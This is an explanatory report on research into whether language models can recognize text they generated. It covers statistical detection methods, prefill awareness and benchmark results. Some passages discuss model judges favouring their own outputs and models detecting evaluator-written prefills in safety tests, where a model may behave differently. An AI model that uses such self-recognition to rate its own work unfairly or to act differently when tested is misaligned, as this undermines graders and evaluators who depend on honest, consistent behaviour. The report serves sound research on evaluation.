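# Language models recognizing their own generated text

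## What does it mean for a language model to recognize its own text?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish text it generated from text that other models generated or people wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied this ability in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) because developers had begun to use models as graders, sometimes of their own output, and a model that recognizes its own output might give it a higher score. Self-recognition also matters for safety testing, where evaluators often write part of a model's reply and then observe how the model continues. A model that detects that it did not write that part may behave differently.

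Panickssery and colleagues use the word "self" in what they call a prosaic sense. They count text as a model's own if the same network produced it, whether or not the network has any notion of itself.

### How a model writes and reads

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the tokens so far, which together make up the context, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer context. A reply of a few hundred words takes hundreds of such rounds. Each prediction depends on everything before it, including the instructions, the user's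 message and the tokens that the model itself produced a moment ago. (Real systems store intermediate results to save time, which leaves the predictions as they were.)

A language model receives each token it generates as input, in the same form as a token that a user typed. Its next-token probabilities depend only on the sequence of tokens, so if someone pastes in exactly the tokens that the model would have generated, every later probability is the same. The model can therefore infer who wrote a passage only from the sequence itself.

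Three quantities describe how well a text fits a model's predictions. Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1. The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats, so "mat" has a surprise of 0.36 nats, "sofa" 1.61 and "roof" 2.30. Entropy is the expected surprise of the next token, the average of those three values weighted by their probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which is 0.80 nats here. If the model were certain of "mat", the entropy would be zero. Perplexity describes a whole text and is the exponential of the average surprise per token. If the sentence continues with "sofa and purred", and the model gave those three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the average surprise is 0.89 nats and the perplexity is about 2.4, equivalent to a choice among 2.4 equally likely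 tokens at each step.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that when a model samples tokens from its unmodified distribution, their surprise equals the distribution's entropy on average. Text by another writer may not have this property. In this example, where the entropy is 0.80 nats, a writer who always chose "mat" would average 0.36 nats of surprise, and one who favored "roof" would average far more than 0.80. This is one reason to think that authorship might leave a statistical trace.

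### Base models, the Assistant and other voices

Developers train a language model in stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the usual account. During pre-training, the network learns to predict how existing documents continue, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. A network that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. This prediction already requires some understanding of people. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference, which required some representation of what each character knew and wanted.

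Post-training then adjusts the network on dialogues between a user and a figure called the Assistant until the Assistant's replies suit the developer. The result is a post-trained model, the kind that most people talk to. Marks and colleagues use "persona" for any character a model learns to simulate. This report uses it more narrowly, for an identity that someone tells the model to adopt, such as a pirate or a librarian, typically in a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation). A character is any speaker or figure within a text the model generates, including David and Linda. The Assistant is the persona a post-trained model has by default.

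G. and Lindsey note that a network never encounters the consequences of its outputs during pre-training. The training procedure scores each prediction against a fixed document, then takes the next token from that document whatever the network predicted. Pre-training therefore doesn't reward a base model for learning what its own writing looks like. A model that produces its own replies during post-training could benefit from recognizing that it is doing so, although some common post-training methods also use replies prepared in advance.

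Researchers borrow the term "on-policy" from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action. A language model's actions are tokens. Text is on-policy if the model itself generated it under the same conditions, and off-policy otherwise, so text a model wrote in one context can be off-policy in another. For example, G. and Lindsey asked a model to describe haggis and took the opening words of its answer, "Haggis is". In a separate request, they asked it to think of a food and explain what makes it interesting, and placed those words at the start of its reply. The words were off-policy there because the model had not chosen haggis itself.

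A prefill is text that someone else puts into the assistant's turn as if the model had written it. Prefills are possible because a chat is one long sequence of tokens in which role markers label each message as the system's, the user's or the assistant's. The surrounding software supplies these markers, and they can be false. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used prefills on harmless questions where a model had a steady preference. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, favoured indie games over blockbusters. The researchers inserted a case for blockbusters in the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn of the conversation. In each case, the role marker attributed to the assistant an opinion it had not expressed.

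### Judges and tests

In the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, one network could serve as generator, evaluator, and authorship identifier. The generator summarized news articles, the evaluator graded summaries, and the authorship identifier answered questions about who had written them. The evaluator is a model judge, and it shows self-preference when it rates its own text higher than the quality warrants. Panickssery and colleagues measure quality by human opinion, so a judge shows the bias if it favours its own summaries over others that human annotators consider equally good. Self-preference does not require self-recognition, because a judge might simply prefer a style that happens to be its own.

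Recognition tests come in two main forms. In a pairwise test, the model sees two texts, one of which it wrote, and has to pick its own. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Models often favor an option because of its position, so careful experimenters ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. In an individual test, the model sees a single text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. This is harder because the model has nothing to compare the text against. A model may also tend to claim nearly every text or nearly none, regardless of who wrote them.

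### Attribution without memory

A language model cannot remember writing a text in an earlier conversation, as a person might remember writing an old letter. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same while people use it, and each new conversation starts with a new context. Anthropic's documentation describes the programming interface for its Claude models as stateless, meaning that a developer sends the entire conversation again with every request. An optional beta feature stores a conversation so that the developer only has to send new messages, but it deletes the stored text within an hour of last use. Some chat products also save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. All of these arrangements give the model saved text to read, but they don't give it a memory of writing.

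When a model identifies a paragraph from last week as its own, it infers authorship from features of the text. The nearest human case is a journalist who has forgotten an unsigned article from twenty years ago but knows her habits well enough to suspect that she wrote it. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of what models know about themselves and their situation, defines self-recognition as recognizing one's own traces without contextual memory.

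Within a single conversation, the earlier turns are in the model's context, but their presence doesn't establish who wrote them. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. The model still has to infer whether it wrote a turn, though it has more evidence than it would for an isolated paragraph because it can compare each turn with the request that prompted it.

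### Four questions in one

"Did you write this?" sounds like one question. Studies of self-recognition have put at least four under that heading:

1. Did a machine write this?
2. Did my kind of model write it, that is, one from the same family or developer?
3. Did I write it?
4. Did I write it here, in this conversation?

The questions of who wrote a text are nested. If I wrote something in this conversation, then I wrote it, my kind of model wrote it, and a machine wrote it. If no machine wrote the text, the answer to every narrower question is also no, but knowing that a machine wrote it leaves those questions open. A test can therefore measure less than its designers hoped. If the alternatives are all human-written, a model can score well by spotting machine prose in general, without knowing its own style. In the study by Panickssery and colleagues, Llama 2 could effectively distinguish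 its summaries only from human ones.

Some researchers separate these questions. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ask models whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and separately which developer's model produced it. Models that recognize machine text can still misidentify its source. For example, judges usually mistake the writing of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation, or training one model on another's output, may be the cause. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tests both whether a model can tell if it wrote a text and whether it can pick the author from a list of ten models. Wang and colleagues address the narrowest question. They define prefill awareness as distinguishing assistant text that the current model produced in the current interaction from text that someone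 supplied or altered.

Whether a language model wrote a given text depends partly on what "I" refers to when the model uses it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several possibilities: the underlying model with its weights, the process running it, all the instances now serving different users, or the one instance in this conversation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five different answers, including the weights, the single instance and the whole model family. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses a list of six that also includes the character. If "I" means this instance, I wrote only my side of this conversation, but if it means the weights, I also wrote a great many texts today in other conversations, which this instance has no access to.

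An experiment by G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, shows how much the answers to this question can differ. G. told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to summarize news articles in one sentence each while playing a pirate. In a fresh context without the pirate instruction, the same model then had to say whether it had written the summaries. They came from a machine, from the right kind of model, and from the same network, but not from the conversation in which the model was asked about them. Asked as the Assistant, the model put the probability that it had written them at about 0.05, against 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian. It also readily claimed summaries by a base model, as though the question had been whether it could have written them. Denying the pirate's work is plainly a mistake if "I" means the network, but defensible if "I" means the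 Assistant, which does not talk like a pirate. A self-recognition score therefore means little until one knows which meaning the experimenter used to mark answers correct, and most experimenters use the network.

### The model as a simulator of characters

*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an influential essay from before ChatGPT, argues that a network trained only to predict text is best thought of as a simulator, and the people and things in its text as simulacra. The network relates to a character roughly as the laws of physics relate to a person taking an exam, where a wrong answer is the person's mistake and not a failure of physics. Shanahan and colleagues develop the idea with twenty questions. A model that has agreed to think of an object may not have chosen one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object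 that fits equally well. They suggest that the model similarly holds open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the text continues. Their account concerns base models, and they warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after further training. Marks and colleagues think the distinction largely survives, with the Assistant as the character being simulated, though they are unsure how complete that picture is. G. and Lindsey interpret their own evidence as a shift from simulation towards what they call enaction, in which the model treats the Assistant's words as its own actions.

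If the simulator view is even roughly right, a single network generates everything in a story, including the weather, the other people in the room and a character's own thoughts, by sampling token by token from the same distribution. The character speaks only through that network, which may be able to recognize text it has generated, so the character might be able to notice something about its world. *Simulators* opens with an image of a figure in an AI-generated story discovering that it is in a simulation. For this to happen, the network would have to detect signs of its own authorship in the scene, and those signs would have to affect what the character says or does. The network could detect the signs without the character reacting to them, because the network is predicting how the story continues, and most characters in stories never suspect that a language model is generating their world.

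## What traces could show a model that a text is its own?

A model can recognize its own text only if that text differs from what other writers would have produced in the same place. If the model and another writer choose their next words with even slightly different probabilities, each token gives a little evidence about which of them wrote the text. This evidence accumulates, so the difference may be detectable over a long passage even if it isn't visible in any one sentence.

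### Adding up the evidence

Call the model's next-token distribution p and the other writer's q. The other writer may be a second model or a person, since a person's next word also has some probability, even if nobody can state the number. A reader who knows both distributions can take each token wₙ in turn, subtract its log probability under q from its log probability under p, and add up the differences:

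Λ = Σ [ln p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − ln q(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

This sum is the log-likelihood ratio, Λ. A positive value favors the model as author, and a negative one favors the other writer. Multiplying the reader's prior odds that the model wrote the text by e^Λ gives the updated odds. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of false attributions correctly identifies more of the model's own texts than a threshold on Λ.

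If the model did write the text, each token adds on average

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

to the sum. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the sum tends to climb on the model's own text.

In a hypothetical language with only three words, the model uses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other writer uses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both choose each word independently of the words before it. Each use of the first word adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 nats, to the log odds that the model wrote the text. The second word subtracts 0.288 nats and the third subtracts 0.693. In the model's text, the average gain is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.3 × 0.288 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.088 nats per token. After 50 tokens the expected total is 4.38 nats, and e^4.38 is about 80, so a reader who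 began with even odds typically ends near 80 to 1 in favor of the model.

Individual texts vary widely around that figure. The standard deviation of the sum after 50 tokens is about 2.9 nats, so odds of 5 to 1 and of 1,400 to 1 are both ordinary outcomes, and roughly 6% of the model's texts would seem more likely to be the other writer's. At 200 tokens that share falls to about one in a thousand. The starting odds matter too. If only one text in a hundred came from the model, evidence of 80 to 1 would still leave slightly less than even odds that the model wrote a given text.

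In real text, both distributions change at every token. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) proves that the reasoning still holds. When one of two known models writes a text, the difference between the text's average surprise under the two models converges to the average KL divergence along the text. The paper's test attributes the text to the model under which it is less surprising, and the upper bounds on the test's error rates shrink exponentially with length. The proof assumes some minimum divergence between the models, since models with identical probabilities can't be distinguished however long the text is.

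A reader often knows p but not q. Radvand and colleagues therefore use a weaker test, which attributes a text to the model if the text's average surprise is within a chosen tolerance of the model's entropy, as it should be for text the model sampled. In the three-word language, the model's own text averages 0.90 nats of surprise, which is also its entropy, while the other writer's text averages 1.15. But suppose a third writer uses the words with probabilities 0.76, 0.04 and 0.20. This writer's text also averages 0.90 nats, although it rarely contains the second word. A reader who knew the third writer's probabilities would gain 0.39 nats per token on the model's own text and could tell the two apart with far fewer tokens than in the first example. The weaker test cannot detect the difference, and its guarantee against false attribution holds only under an assumption that rules out such writers.

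### Stand-ins for the unknown writer

This problem is severe for anyone trying to detect machine text from the outside, because q would have to cover every human writer. The simplest detectors leave out q and classify a text as machine-written if its average log probability under some model is high enough.

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model wrote a text by comparing the text with slight rewrites of it. The method blanks out about 15% of the words, in two-word spans, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. The suspected model then scores the original and up to 100 rewrites by the probability it assigns them. If it wrote the original, the wording usually lies near a local peak in probability, so most changes lower the score. Changes to a person's wording may lower or raise it. On news articles from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT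 had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5.) *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaced the rewriting with a calculation from next-token probabilities that takes less compute.

In one DetectGPT experiment, Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-J, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 each score text from all three models. Detection worked best when the model that wrote the text also scored it. A model's probabilities therefore contain information about its own text that another model's probabilities only partly capture.

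Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, dealt with a different difficulty, the missing prompt. Someone asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and it obliged with "Dr. Capy Cosmos". Given the request, the topic is exactly what one would expect. Without it, the combination is so odd that Falcon, a small open model, assigned the passage a higher perplexity than it assigns to typical human text. Binoculars corrects for this with a second model:

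B = log perplexity of the text under model 1 / log cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2

The cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are to the other, averaged over the same text. An odd topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio can stay low if the wording is machine-like. The capybara passage scored 0.73, and Binoculars labels a text machine-written if it scores below 0.901. Across a range of document types, the method caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging 0.01% of human ones.

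It did so with two Falcon models and no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so it detects something language models have in common. This helps determine whether a machine wrote a text, but it does little to help a model distinguish its own text from a closely related model's.

Researchers now use these scores mostly as baselines or alongside other detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tried Binoculars with two pairs of models. It dropped the Qwen version, which had an AUROC of only 0.702 on English, and kept the Falcon version alongside a trained detector from the company Pangram. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Binoculars did much better than *Fast-DetectGPT* on text from newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, but still made many mistakes. Trained detectors learn from labeled examples. Pangram trains its network on human texts and machine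 texts that closely match them, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

By November 2026, general-purpose models had caught up with trained detectors. Desai and colleagues gave each model a single document and fixed instructions, with no tools, examples or probabilities for the text. On a pool of about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-generated texts. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none.

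### Why an unsurprising text may be someone else's

Memorized text is the clearest case. A model trained on many copies of the US Constitution can predict it almost word for word. Hans and colleagues found that the Constitution scored 0.76 on Binoculars, far into the machine range, and that three of the 11 famous texts they tested fell on the machine side of the threshold. Comparing surprise with entropy does not help, because the model predicts each next token of a memorized passage with near certainty, so both quantities are close to zero. The full likelihood ratio would work better if q described a person quoting the Constitution. The model and the person would both reproduce it word for word, so the sum would correctly stay near zero, since a faithful copy gives almost no evidence about who copied it.

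Models asked about authorship don't necessarily mistake low-entropy text for their own. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy while reading well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence, yet almost never claimed to have written them. Its answers therefore can't depend on low entropy alone. Recognizing the Declaration would be enough for the model to rule itself out as the author.

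Human prose can also be predictable when the writer has a small vocabulary and uses regular sentences, which may be one reason commercial detectors have misclassified so many language learners' essays. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liang and colleagues that such detectors marked 48–76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. The error is avoidable, since Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of another set of learners' essays.

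The missing prompt also affects a model that is judging its own text. If someone pastes the text into a new conversation without the original request, it becomes off-policy, and the model may assign low probability to its own words. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) found that, for short news summaries, perplexity separated a model's own work from human work almost perfectly when the prompt was present, but roughly at chance or worse when it was absent. Without the prompt, human summaries tended to have lower perplexity under Ministral-3-8B than the model's own summaries did.

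Sampling settings complicate the comparison further because software often samples only from the more likely tokens, which makes a model's text less surprising than its unrestricted entropy would suggest. Mitchell and colleagues found that two common restrictions of this kind made machine text slightly easier to detect on average. But a reader who expected surprise to match entropy exactly could reject the model's own text as too predictable.

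### A trace in the text and a model that can read it

In all of the statistical tests so far, outside software reads a model's probabilities and calculates with them. Some interfaces, such as Anthropic's for Claude, do not expose token probabilities. Radvand and colleagues show how to estimate them in such cases by sampling the next token repeatedly, often about a thousand times at each position.

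A model reading a text in a conversation has no access to the probabilities it assigned when it wrote the text, so it has to recompute them. At each position it predicts the next token, and it receives the actual token one position later. To run anything like a likelihood-ratio test, it would have to carry each prediction forward, compare it with the actual token, and accumulate the results over hundreds of positions. It would also have to estimate how likely another writer would have been to choose the same tokens, and then use the result when asked who wrote the text. Next-token training directly rewards only the predictions, although inferring what kind of author wrote a text helps predict the rest of it.

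There is some evidence that models carry out parts of this process. G. and Lindsey found internal activity in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that tracks how surprising the most recent token was, so the network compares at least some of its predictions with the actual tokens. But when the same model reported whether someone had prefilled its answer, it relied on a different internal pathway. G. proposes that a model playing a distinctive persona judges a text against what the Assistant would have written, so the Assistant is the alternative writer, q. The evidence for this is correlational, and nobody has identified a circuit that performs the test.

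A text can also contain a trace for years before any model can detect it. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same 860 documents and asked whether a person or a machine had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Since the documents didn't change, the improvement came from the models. Writing out the evidence before answering also raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than 10 points when the task was to recognize a person's ideas in machine-written prose.

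A model may also answer that it did not write a text even when the statistical trace is intact. Hans and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B-chat to write like a pirate and found that the detector Binoculars missed only 1% more of its texts than before. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was asked, as the Assistant, whether it had written its own pirate summaries, it answered no for nearly all of them. The two tests used different models and different questions, but a change of voice that barely affects a detector can apparently be enough to reverse a model's answer about whether it wrote a text.

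### Cues beyond token probabilities

G. and Lindsey suspect that models combine several strategies, including recognizing their own style and the dispositions of their default persona, and comparing a text with an earlier intention. The table lists three other cues a model could use.

| Cue | How it could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The text has the model's usual phrases, rhythm and formatting | Another model may have learned from its output, or a persona may have changed its voice |
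| Content | The text makes the points and uses the examples the model would choose | Other writers given the same request may choose them too |
| Quality | The text is about as good as the model's own work | Any equally capable writer fits |
| Role marker | The chat format labels the text as the assistant's | Whoever controls the software can put any text under that label |
| Earlier intention | The text follows a topic or plan the model settled on before writing | Someone else's text may happen to match the plan |

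The content of a text can show that a machine contributed to it, even when none of the machine's wording remains. In one dataset used by Desai and colleagues, people retold stories in their own words from ideas that a model had supplied. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the prose to a person in every such case in the sample, and the ideas to a machine in 98% of them. A test based on token probabilities would have had little evidence to use, since the people chose the words.

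A model's stated reasons for such judgments do not always determine them. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

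The role marker and the earlier intention are available only in the conversation where the text appeared. If an experimenter pastes the text alone into a fresh context, the model loses both and has to rely on style, content, quality and whatever it can recompute about how well it predicts the text.

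## Can a model pick out its own text when asked?

Language models without special training often beat chance when asked which of two texts they wrote, but much of their success comes from picking whichever text is better or longer. When shown one text at a time, most do little better than guessing.

### Summaries of the news

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 each summarized the articles. The researchers matched the models' punctuation and initial capitals to those of the human summaries so that formatting wouldn't reveal the author.

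In the pairwise test, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the other two models and of people with 73.5% accuracy, without training for the task. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50% overall, but they had difficulty when the other summary came from a stronger model, as GPT-3.5 did with GPT-4's. All three were most accurate when a person had written the other summary.

The order of the summaries strongly affected the models' choices. Across the recognition and preference questions, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the two summaries swapped places, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Panickssery and colleagues therefore averaged the probability each model gave the correct option over both orders.

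In the individual test, scores fell for every model, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any real degree, even though it answered "no" for nearly every summary, including its own. The score was based on the probability of a "yes", so it could reflect a small difference between two summaries even when the model answered "no" to both. The researchers divided the probability of a "yes" for the model's own summary by the sum of that probability and the probability of a "yes" for another author's summary. For example, if GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 3% for its own summary and 2% for Llama 2's, it would answer "no" both times but score 3/(3 + 2), or 60%.

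After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy (the researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4). Even short summaries therefore contain enough evidence of authorship for these models to learn to recognize their own, although they mostly didn't use that evidence before fine-tuning.

The result for untrained models may not extend far beyond news summaries. Panickssery and colleagues mention a 2023 test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 scored below 50%, lower than GPT-3.5.

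### The best answer or one's own

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted the security questions that banks use to verify customers' identities. They told ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write questions that would reveal whether an answer came from another instance of the same model. Some questions required an arbitrary choice, such as inventing an entity with three unique powers. Others required a poem or a letter count, and one written by Gemini 1.0 Pro was about the last concert the respondent had attended in a large stadium.

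All ten models answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or a company. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five, and gave more than 45,000 verdicts in all.

Some models did well, but others scored far below chance. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would score near 50%, so GPT-3.5 was responding to some difference between the answers but picking the wrong one as its own. The models also largely picked the same models' answers as their own, in an order that resembled public leaderboards of general ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer a model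 preferred, without mentioning authorship.

They concluded that the models were picking the best answer, whoever had written it. They suggest that preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people like, may lead it to treat "mine" and "best" as the same thing. This was a conjecture, since they had no independent measure of answer quality, but a further experiment fits it. When the models saw answers to different questions, with the questions hidden, many of their choices moved towards 50%, as one would expect if they normally compare how well two answers address the same question.

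To compare tests with different numbers of options, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a noisy score and picks the highest. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for other models' answers and X for the model's own. If X is zero, the model is guessing. With two options, its accuracy is Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A model with X = 1 would be right 76% of the time with two options and about 49% of the time with five, where guessing gives 20%. For many of the ten models, the results with two, three and five options implied similar values of X, so their tendency to pick or avoid their own answers did not depend much on the number of options.

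High scores on particular questions often came from telltale openings. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user or express excitement, and Claude 3 Opus often began by explaining that an AI system couldn't really do what the user asked, then did it anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus recognized its own 82% of the time when they had a preamble, and 62% of the time when they had neither a preamble nor a refusal. Llama 3 70B scored 80% and 67%. Both models stayed above chance without these cues, but the answers still differed in quality, so the remaining accuracy above chance might also come from picking the best answer.

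### People as the other author

Laine and colleagues included self-recognition in their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Li and colleagues, who reused the task in *AwarenessBench*, describe how it works. A model receives the first 128 characters of a text and continues it. The experimenters pair its continuation with the original, human-written one and label the two writers entity 1 and entity 2. One version asks the model which entity it is. Another shows the model a labeled pair, then a new unlabeled pair, and asks which entity wrote each of the new texts.

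The matching version requires no self-knowledge, since a reader who had never heard of language models could match the new texts to the labeled examples by style. The version that asks the model which entity it is requires it to know that it is a machine, but not which model it is, because the other author is always a person.

Laine and colleagues found that several models scored above chance. In *AwarenessBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model overall, scored above 50 out of 100 on all 15 abilities, including self-recognition, where guessing gives 50. Three people who tried the task in a pilot got everything right, though they had presumably written none of the texts. The sample is very small, but it suggests that telling human from machine writing is enough to do well.

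### One text at a time

*Know Thyself?*, from October 2025, tested models on a harder task. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. The texts were stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then classified all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, as its own or not.

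Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. These figures sound high, but only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always said "no" would score 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by scoring the two kinds of text separately and then averaging:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P(yes | own text) + P(no | other text)]

The model that always says "no" gets 0% of its own 100 texts right and 100% of the other 900, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that always says "yes" would have a raw accuracy of 10%, but its balanced accuracy would also be 50%. Neither model can recognize its own text, and balanced accuracy gives them the same score.

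In *Know Thyself?*, raw accuracy mainly reflected how readily a model claimed authorship. DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok and GPT-5 almost never did. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed most of the long ones, and the lowest accuracy on those texts was 11.4%, close to what a model would get by claiming everything.

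The ten models also tried to pick each text's author from a list of all ten. They were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. They attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author. Telling the models that the author was one of the ten did not change the main results.

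The reasoning traces suggest that this bias has little to do with style. Models tended to associate good writing with GPT and Claude, which they regarded as the most advanced families. In one trace, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it believed OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. A model that believes this would fail to name itself even if it knew its own style well. Researchers have since asked newer models to name the model that wrote a text.

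### Quality, format and subject

By 2026, some studies had found substantial self-recognition and others almost none. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (August 2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues investigated whether differences in test design explained the conflict. They had 21 models answer 250 prompts, which asked for summaries of how-to articles, ordinary chat replies, answers to safety-related questions, and code. The models then judged texts in pairs or singly, with the texts placed either in the user's message or in earlier assistant turns. When scoring judgments of single texts, the researchers gave a model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, as in balanced accuracy.

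Scores were higher and more spread out with pairs of texts than with single texts. When the pairs appeared in the user's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more in all four subjects. Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on the how-to summaries, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell well below 50% in several subjects. With single texts, most models scored close to 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth.

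St. Amand and colleagues measured quality with ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Davidson and colleagues lacked such an independent measure. A model with a 100-point lead in Arena ratings would win about 64% of votes. When the pair of texts appeared in the user's message, each 100 points of lead over the other author raised a model's recognition accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Models recognized their own text almost perfectly against much weaker authors and did worse than chance against stronger ones.

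The researchers also asked 18 of the models which text in each pair was better. Models that preferred their own text more often also tended to recognize it more often, and this preference accounted for 61–89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the subject. Davidson and colleagues' explanation therefore holds for a newer and larger set of models, but it is incomplete. The gap in ratings accounted for only 23–34% of the variation in a given model's accuracy within a subject, perhaps partly because a rating describes a model in general and not the particular text being judged.

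### Longer code

Code makes it easier to see which features models respond to, because researchers can measure its style and change it without changing what the program does. In *Style, Not Self* (September 2026), Barkhordar and Thapa had five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast) solve Python problems from three standard collections. Each model then tried to recognize its own solutions.

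With single solutions, balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for all 15 combinations of model and problem collection. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 attempts, and Claude Haiku did so at most 6% of the time. Grok and Gemini answered "yes" for 58% to 97% of solutions, depending on the collection and on whose code it was. Raw accuracy, which ranged from 38% to 67%, would have made these tendencies look like differences in ability. For example, Claude Haiku scored 65.7% on one collection, but would have scored 66.7% by always answering "no".

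The results varied far more with pairs. Barkhordar and Thapa tested 14 combinations of a model and a rival author, and the table shows eight of them.

| Model asked | Other author | Picked its own solution | Its own solution was longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 53% |
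| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 67% |
| Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 | 41.1% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 6% |

Across all 14 combinations, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. Whether a model seemed to recognize itself could therefore depend on its opponent. Claude Haiku was right in 84% of its pairs with DeepSeek, whose code was shorter, and in 32% of its pairs with GPT-5. In GPT-5's pairs with Grok, always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time, compared with GPT-5's 81.9%.

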